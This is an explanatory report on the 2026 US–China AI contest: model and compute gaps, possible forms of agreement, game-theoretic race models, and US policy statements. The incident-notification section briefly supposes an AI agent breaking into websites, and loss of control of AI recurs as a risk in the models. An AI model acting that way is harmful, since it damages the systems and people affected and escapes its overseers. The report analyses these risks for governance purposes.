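# The US–China contest over AI and whether China would join international AI governance

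## The contest and what joining an agreement could mean

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments see a lead in it as a source of wealth and military strength. Each cites the other's progress as a reason not to hold back its own companies. Whether they could accept common rules became a practical diplomatic question in 2026. In July, China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body. After a summit in late September, Washington and Beijing agreed to keep talking about AI and to open a line for warning each other of dangerous incidents, VOA reported.

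Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers often measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A developer can keep a finished model closed, so that customers can use it only through the company's own service, or publish its trained parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify.

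Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Since 2026 the Trump administration has also used the word for AI in general, which is why Washington calls its talks with Beijing the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, even though they are largely about systems that already exist.

### What each side wants and where it is strong

Economic output is the most obvious prize. If AI raises productivity as widely as its developers expect, the country whose firms sell the models, chips and cloud services will collect much of the revenue. So far that country is the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

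Military advantage is harder to observe from outside. Armed forces want AI for sorting intelligence, planning, autonomous weapons, and attacking or defending computer networks. Of these uses, only network attack and defence has produced much public testing comparing the two countries' models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, attack a simulated corporate network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5.

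The contest also covers technical standards, the formats, interfaces and test methods that let different firms' products work together. A country whose companies write these standards gains customers who would find it expensive to switch, and some influence over what counts as a safe product. Open-weight models may help China shape standards, since developers abroad can build on them without permission and run them cheaply. By November 2025, CAISI already saw a growing number of Chinese companies at the frontier of open-weight models.

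The American strengths are chips, money and the most capable models. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which summarises Stanford University's annual AI survey, credits the United States with 50 notable models to China's 30 and with $285.9 billion of private investment. It also reports that China leads in research publications and robots. The survey, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Neither country controls its whole chip supply, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply.

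Analysts often cite electricity as a Chinese advantage, though the argument is mostly a forecast. One contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong forum discussion, sees a serious chance that China will overtake the United States after 2030, because by then China may have mastered the most advanced chip-printing machines and American data centres may be short of power.

### How far apart the models are

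In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. That is about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, though they are often used to represent the gap between the US and China.

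In July, UK AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, only on hacking tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

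The lag between open and closed models does not directly measure China's lag behind the United States, because companies in both countries release both kinds. Epoch AI's data include closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and open American ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. If a Chinese company kept its best model closed, open models would look weaker even though Chinese capabilities had not declined. A strong open release by an American company would shrink the lag without any Chinese progress. The distinction probably mattered little in the spring of 2026, when Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored slightly above Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, but a change of policy at one or two companies could alter that. UK AISI's estimate also covers only one field, and the institute warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from it.

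Direct comparisons of the two countries show a somewhat longer lag. By Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. On 1 May 2026, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of six months.

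CAISI uses item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations, treating models as pupils and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to the record of successes and failures, then plots ability against release date. The lag is the time since American frontier models reached the Chinese model's current ability. In the May evaluation GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

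The measured gap between US and Chinese models depends heavily on which tasks the tests include. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96% on one set of contest mathematics problems. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%. CAISI calculates that V4 would be only two months behind if judged by the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out that DeepSeek itself conceded a gap of 3 to 6 months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, likewise found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

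This is a reason to discount the 2.7% performance difference on which Caixin Global based its claim of "near parity". CAISI is a US government body, so readers in Beijing will discount its numbers too. But it committed to its list of benchmarks before it had the results, and developers cannot easily train a model for a test they have never seen.

Six to eight months is therefore the best estimate for mid-2026, and it covers only publicly released models. The trend is unclear. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so its July figure seemed to show the gap narrowing, but in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on its own cyber index. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the overall gap may be widening, because American firms now use AI to speed up development of the next generation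 of models. If it is right, the difference in ability would grow even if the lag in months stayed the same.

### How far apart they are in compute

The gap in computing power is much wider. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's May 2025 count of known computing clusters had put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. The methods differ, so the lower figure for China is not evidence that its share fell.

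All such numbers for China are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems in a country that discloses little. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. That implies a total near 2 million, or about 12% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide, which is reasonably close to the customs estimate. None of these figures includes chips abroad that Chinese customers rent through the cloud, a practice Epoch AI describes as generally permitted under current American rules.

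China's own chip production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, partly because American export controls restrict what it can buy. Epoch AI says the immediate shortage is of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and it expects the weaker performance of each chip to begin to matter more by 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of that of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

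Chinese developers have trailed the frontier by well under a year on average, while China's share of compute was about a seventh of the American share. This combination makes bargaining awkward. VOA quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, as saying that the United States is ahead but China is still close enough to believe it can catch up.

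### Five kinds of commitment

An agreement on AI can require anything from a meeting to a halt in training, and a government willing to meet may refuse to halt training. The main possibilities, from least to most demanding for the state that joins, are talks, incident notification, shared testing standards, limits on use and limits on development.

Talks require little beyond officials' time. But a government cannot easily claim ignorance of a danger it has described to its rival, and its account of the risks may hint at what its own models can do. The other side needs to see people with authority and technical knowledge taking part, and to get some real information from them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that a conversation about risk is the "low-hanging fruit". McGuire suspects that the modest results of the September summit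 are close to the most the relationship allows.

Incident notification means giving up the option of hiding an accident. It also requires domestic reporting, because a government can pass on only what it knows. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each country would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to handle notifications. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects notifications to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

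When a government receives no warnings from the other side, there may have been no incidents, or someone may have concealed one. To judge which, it would want to see that the other country has a working reporting law and a staffed office, and it would compare the warnings it receives with the incidents it detects itself. A warning can also expose a weakness in the sender's networks, so Triolo expects that how long the warning channel lasts will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

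Shared testing standards would settle disputes like the one over whether DeepSeek V4 Pro is two or eight months behind. A state that accepts them gives up the freedom to choose flattering tests and may have to reveal dangerous abilities in its companies' best models. The other state must be able to repeat the tests and get the same results. The burden would fall unevenly because Chinese and American models differ in how accessible they are. CAISI examined GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's help by downloading the published parameters and running them on its own servers. It tested the closed American models with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. A Chinese institute would need consent from the American companies to do the same, and those companies hold the most capable models. The joint test of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can examine a model together, but they were allies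 and the model belonged to neither.

Under limits on use, a state keeps the technology but promises not to use it for certain purposes, such as launching major military action without a human decision. It gives up military options, especially speed, which is most tempting when a commander fears that the enemy's machines will act first. Outsiders have little to inspect, because the same software can wait for a human order or proceed without one, and switching between the two may take only a change of settings. The other side would have to rely on published doctrine, what it can observe of exercises and perhaps records opened after an incident. This kind of promise can therefore require a state to give up less than a cap on training would, yet be harder to check.

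Both countries would give up the most under limits on development. The leader would lose some of its lead, the follower would lose a chance to overtake, and both would lose revenue. Each would need to know how many advanced chips the other has, where they are and what they are computing. A ceiling on training compute, the most obvious rule, would need constant revision. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ and has nearly the same score on Epoch AI's index. The Grok figure is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, a ceiling low enough to block Grok 4 would have allowed Kimi K2.5. Counting chips is no easier, since the high estimate of chip smuggling into China is more than five times the low one. Large sites are easier to find. Epoch AI estimated the size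 of the Horinger site partly from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, but such images can't distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary commercial work.

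## Why each side fears restraining itself alone

A government that limits its own AI development can't be sure that its rival will do the same. If both countries slow down, both avoid much of the danger, but a country that slows down alone may give the other a lasting lead and will still suffer if the other's system goes badly wrong. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this fear rules out an agreement and when reassurance would be enough to make one possible.

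### A two-state example

Suppose two equally capable states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. Winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 6. A catastrophe, such as losing control of the new system, is worth −20 to both states, whichever of them caused it. If only one state races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race, they are equally likely to win. These values are invented to illustrate how the best choice changes with the risk of catastrophe.

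If p₁ is the chance of catastrophe with one racer and p₂ the chance with two, the average payoffs are:

- 6 for each state if both hold back
- 10(1 − p₁) − 20p₁, or 10 − 30p₁, for a state that races alone
- −20p₁ for a state that holds back alone
- 5(1 − p₂) − 20p₂, or 5 − 25p₂, for each state if both race

| Risk with one racer | Risk with two racers | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
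|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 6 | 8.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 30% | 6 | 4 | −4 | −2.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 6 | −2 | −8 | −10 |

When the risks are 5% and 10%, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a state gets 8.5 by racing and 6 by holding back, and if the rival races, it gets 2.5 by racing and −1 by holding back. So both race and get 2.5 each, though they would get 6 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both keep silent than if they both betray. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who developed it in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute.

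At 20% and 30%, a state does best to copy its rival. If the rival holds back, a state gets 6 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If the rival races, it gets −2.5 by racing and −4 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either could catch a rabbit alone. Shared restraint and a race are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone.

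At 40% and 60%, a state does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. Even if the rival races, the state gets −8 by holding back and −10 by racing too.

Racing alone stops being worthwhile when 10 − 30p₁ falls below 6, which happens once p₁ passes 4/30, or about 13%. This threshold does not depend on the payoff for losing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the LessWrong forum, uses slightly different payoffs and also concludes that the harm from losing, however great, never by itself turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the essay's model, the game switches between the two at a 10% risk of catastrophe if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1% risk if it is 99 times as bad.

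In a stag hunt, the more a state fears losing, the more it needs to trust its rival before holding back. At risks of 20% and 30%, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 43% chance that its rival will too. If losing were worth −10 instead of 0, as it might be to a government facing a rival with military dominance, the state would need to be 75% sure. Two governments could therefore agree that a shared pause is the best outcome and still race.

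A state whose rival is already racing gains an even chance of winning if it joins in, but it also adds to the danger. Joining is worthwhile if 5(1 − p₂) is greater than 20(p₂ − p₁), so the harm of a catastrophe matters only in proportion to the extra risk that the second racer brings, p₂ − p₁. If the second racer adds no risk, joining is always worthwhile, however terrible the catastrophe, because the state faces the same chance of disaster whether or not it joins.

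*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this point to explain why nuclear deterrence may be a poor guide to AI. Under nuclear deterrence, waiting keeps the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the more a state would have to gain before it struck first. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting does not reduce the chance of global catastrophe, so the expected harm from one does not affect the decision. The model is probably too bleak if competition makes developers careless, because a second racer then adds to the risk.

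### When cheating pays

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement can hold if each side is likely enough to discover cheating in time. In the earlier 5% and 10% case, let q be the chance that the other side catches cheating before the head start becomes decisive, so that both return to an equal race. A side that cheats gets 2.5 if it is caught in time and 8.5 otherwise, for an average of 8.5 − 6q. Keeping the agreement gives 6, so cheating is worse when q is above 2.5/6, or about 42%. Monitoring can therefore miss more than half of all violations and still deter them, provided that the injured side will race in response.

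Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, work out a similar condition. These guarantees are a proposed technology in which a secure processor attached to an AI chip would prove how the chip had been used, or block forbidden uses. Aarne and Petrie set the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and treat both losing and catastrophe as worth 0. Cheating is then unprofitable if

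U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

where U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the defector's chance of winning is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie expect quick detection to keep that chance close to 50%. The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 56%.

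By the same inequality, no head start would make defection worthwhile once P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning. If U(W) is 1.5, that threshold is one-third. The paper gives the threshold as 1/U(W), or two-thirds, which appears to be a slip.

Aarne and Petrie apply the condition to joining an agreement as well as to keeping one, and the leading country is the harder one to persuade to join. They suggest that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join, but at their own illustrative values it would not, because racing would be worth 1.08 times as much to it as the agreement (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8). For it to join, the risk of catastrophe would have to be above about 17%, or the weaker side would have to offer concessions that made the agreement more valuable to it. The United States has roughly seven times China's compute and could easily see itself as the leader.

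Aarne and Petrie also assume that losing is as bad as catastrophe, which makes agreements look more stable than they probably are. They acknowledge that states would likely prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI. A government that thinks it could tolerate losing has less to fear from the race that its cheating might start.

### How rivalry affects caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, which explains why competition might raise the risk of disaster. In the model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and it causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at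 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than disaster.

Suppose n teams are racing to build AI, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. Each chooses a safety level s, from 0 to 1, and has enmity e toward its rivals, where 1 is the most bitter. If a team cuts safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, where µ measures how much capability matters relative to safety in deciding the winner. Winning is worth se more to the team than seeing a rival win. The cut also raises the team's chance of causing a disaster by ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the overall risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. If µ is 1, two teams with enmity 1 face a 50% risk. Halving their enmity removes the risk, while five teams with enmity 1 face an 80% risk.

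In the model, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two bitter rivals know each other's capability. The leader then chooses only as much safety as its lead allows, so it takes great risks when the race is close. A publicly measured Chinese lag of six to eight months might therefore encourage less caution than a lag of unknown size. But the model concerns knowledge of what a rival can do, not of whether it is keeping a promise, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

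In their model, teams adjust their safety by degrees and have no agreement to join. Abraham and colleagues instead ask when two countries would choose to accelerate toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Reaching AGI first is worth A and reaching it second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount c. A country that keeps to a slower pace while the other accelerates still has a chance x, less than a half, of arriving first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and otherwise a coordination game with the same structure as a stag hunt. Restraint is never the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because both countries lose c whether one accelerates or both do.

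Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any of them. The more distant AGI seems, the more the earnings before it arrives matter compared with the final prize. They conclude that this helps cooperation if slower development brings better returns in that period. That condition is doubtful while faster development brings in customers and revenue. If racing also brings better returns before AGI arrives, a distant AGI makes restraint harder to sustain.

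Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, offer the most favourable case for a moratorium. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. A state that pauses runs no risk of causing a catastrophe, and one that races runs a 15% risk if it wins. Four other quantities determine the outcome: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build it. The model has four possible outcomes, which the authors call worlds:

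- In "Safe Harmony", both states pause.
- In "Preemption", both race.
- In "Trust", either a shared pause or a race is stable, as in a stag hunt.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

Under the paper's formulas, equal rivals in a winner-take-all contest with little technical uncertainty both race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the world of Trust, and above 8.9 both pause. If the winner's advantage is smaller or the technology is more uncertain, both boundaries fall and a pause becomes easier.

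The results change if one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the follower races anyway. Part of the reason is that the contest in this model continues even when both states pause. The leader keeps its 88% chance of winning, so a shared pause suits it well and offers the follower little. A real moratorium that preserved existing positions could have the same effect, and Beijing would have reason to ask what it gained by accepting one.

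Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, which would move the two countries towards a pause. Their evidence is mainly open letters, Western opinion polls, and the safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024. It shows that concern spread, but it shows little about how much harm leaders in Washington or Beijing now think a catastrophe would do.

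### Disagreement, companies and the value of winning

In the models, both governments mostly hold the same view of the risk. Suppose instead that one puts it at 5% and 10% and the other at 20% and 30%. The less worried government races whatever happens. The more worried one would prefer a shared pause, but it races too once it understands its rival's position, so convincing only one side of the danger is not enough to prevent a race.

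Greater alarm on one side can weaken an agreement. A government that believes the risks are 40% and 60% would hold back even if its rival raced, so it can't credibly threaten to start racing if it catches its rival cheating. The 42% calculation depended on that threat. Without it, the government would need another penalty, such as trade sanctions.

Expert opinion does not settle which estimate is right. Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Roussel and colleagues cite figures from the same body of research showing that 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. These answers fall on both sides of the 13% threshold in the two-state example, and the survey did not cover the risk from a single country racing alone.

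Companies complicate the problem because each has its own reasons to race. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and both companies keep building. A company that succeeds can keep much of the profit, but the whole world would share the harm from a disaster. If it stopped, domestic rivals would also take its customers. In most of the cases Armstrong and colleagues examine, adding more teams increases the danger. A treaty between two governments would leave that danger in place unless each also restrained its own companies. Governments have laws and inspectors to restrain companies at home, but not to restrain a foreign state. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries control the pace of their companies. Roussel and colleagues note that elections can also push leaders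 towards short-term choices that go against the national interest.

The strongest reason to doubt that the race is a prisoner's dilemma may be that winning is worth less than advocates of racing think. In the two-state example, if the value of winning falls from 10 to 7, racing alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of under 4% instead of 13%. Doubling the harm of catastrophe lowers that threshold only to 8%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first country to build AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate everyone else. A large lead might provide it, but a lead of one generation of models might not, especially if turning software into military strength requires factories and weapons. A country that falls behind can steal a model or train its own on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Gaining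 a lead very quickly would also increase the chance that nobody controlled the winning system.

The main uncertainty is whether AI will soon speed up AI research enough to turn a lead of months into a much larger difference in ability. American companies already use their models for AI research, so this possibility deserves more weight than it did when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote their paper in July 2025.

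A state that fears falling too far behind could also attack its rival's project. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, even though cooperation produces the most economic growth. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation. Sabotage makes a decisive victory less likely, but it could lead to war.

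Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their argument with a series of payoff tables, starting with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, shared restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and restraint alone 0. They reduce the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, then reduce racing alone to 3 because victory may not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing now ties with restraint if the rival holds back and still beats it by 1 to 0 if the rival races. A government with any doubt about its rival would therefore race. They say that only the order of the numbers matters, and that the tables leave out the possibility that extinction is much worse than domination by a rival.

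Their case for restraint therefore depends on how each country's conduct affects the other's, which the tables do not capture. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already called the contest a "trust dilemma" and argued that the beliefs used to justify an American race also imply that racing would be extremely dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state that starts racing may convince its rival that it must race too. They decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they think no government is in that position.

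## How American leaders use the contest in arguments about regulation

President Donald Trump has opposed most AI regulation since he returned to office in January 2025, usually arguing that it would help China catch up. In the autumn of 2026 he began to say more often that he could accept some safeguards, as long as the United States stayed ahead. He has not said what those safeguards would be.

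### From the AI Action Plan to the White House Accord

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". Abiri recounts this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises this way of thinking. By July federal policy was organised around the AI race. The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), better known as the AI Action Plan, opens with a statement by Trump that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

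Trump issued three executive orders alongside the plan, which the law firm Akin Gump summarised in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). One sped up the building of data centres, another promoted exports of American AI systems, and the third directed federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy and ideological neutrality first. None of the orders limited how powerful a model a company could build. However, the plan gave CAISI the job of checking frontier models for national-security risks.

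The administration objected even more firmly to international rules. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. That same week, though, Trump told the General Assembly that his government would develop an AI system to help enforce the treaty banning biological weapons.

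In December 2025 Trump turned to state AI laws, ordering the Justice Department to challenge them in court and asking his adviser David Sacks to draft a single federal law to replace them (Lautier, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*). The following June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" America faced on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

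In September 2026 pressure for regulation came from within the AI industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, and the heads of rival companies backed him. Trump dismissed talk of an AI takeover as a "hoax" in a phone call to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and added: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also claimed that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Scribner, in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026), reports that last claim alongside a statement made the same day by a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, who also criticised the calls for a slowdown, describing them as "fear-mongering".

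Ten days later, before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards during the visit, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). Both governments publicly opposed a slowdown but did not necessarily agree about rules.

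The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, in which each company promises to:

- monitor what its models can do during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not break into other systems
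- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it as well
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The companies added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later. For now, nobody can enforce them. Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026) records that when a reporter asked Trump whether the Accord was binding, he answered, "I think it's morally binding, yeah". The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name its members or define its powers.

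The Accord has two gaps as a basis for an agreement with China. Companies report to their own boards, and none of the four promises requires anyone to tell the government about an accident, so the Accord would not supply the reports that an incident channel needs. The Accord also has no common auditor or single method of testing, as Business Standard points out in *US AI accord*. Two American companies could therefore pass their audits while meeting quite different standards.

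An executive order issued the same day directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. Until agencies settle on a definition, a US promise about "SI" could cover anything from a chatbot to a system far more capable than any human.

### After the midterm elections

Trump's Republican Party lost both the House and the Senate on 3 November, as CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) records. In an interview with Ross Douthat that CBS broadcast five days later, Trump said he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety and did not mind guardrails. But he would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said "has no guardrails, by the way". His position had changed less than Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* suggests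 in presenting these remarks as a new openness. Trump had opposed a slowdown without ruling out all guardrails as early as 13 September, Duster reported in *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026), and his condition about China had not changed.

Lautier's account of the interview helps explain what Trump meant by managing the risk. Douthat reminded him that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%. Trump replied that China would have the technology anyway and that the danger was less real than people claimed. He said the Justice Department could manage the risk, and that he had advised the head of one large AI company to prepare for prison. Prosecution may make executives more careful, but it comes after the harm, so it would be of little use against a catastrophe on the scale Douthat described.

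Bessent set out a more orderly position on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. He said the new dialogue with Beijing was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He said they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences. ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) observed that none of this committed either country to slowing down.

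On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that called for careful management. He added that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he was due to meet Xi later that day. Afterwards he told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

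These statements can be reconciled. Trump objects to foreign authority over American companies and to anything that might make them lose their lead. A safeguard that Washington designs and Beijing voluntarily matches would meet both objections. But without definitions, neither government has made a commitment that the other could accuse it of breaking.

### What the race argument has to assume

The case against regulation usually combines three claims: rules slow American firms, China has no comparable rules, and even a short Chinese lead would be decisive. The argument depends on all three. If rules caused little delay, or if Chinese companies faced similar delays, regulation would barely affect the race. If a short lead did not matter much, the United States could accept some delay.

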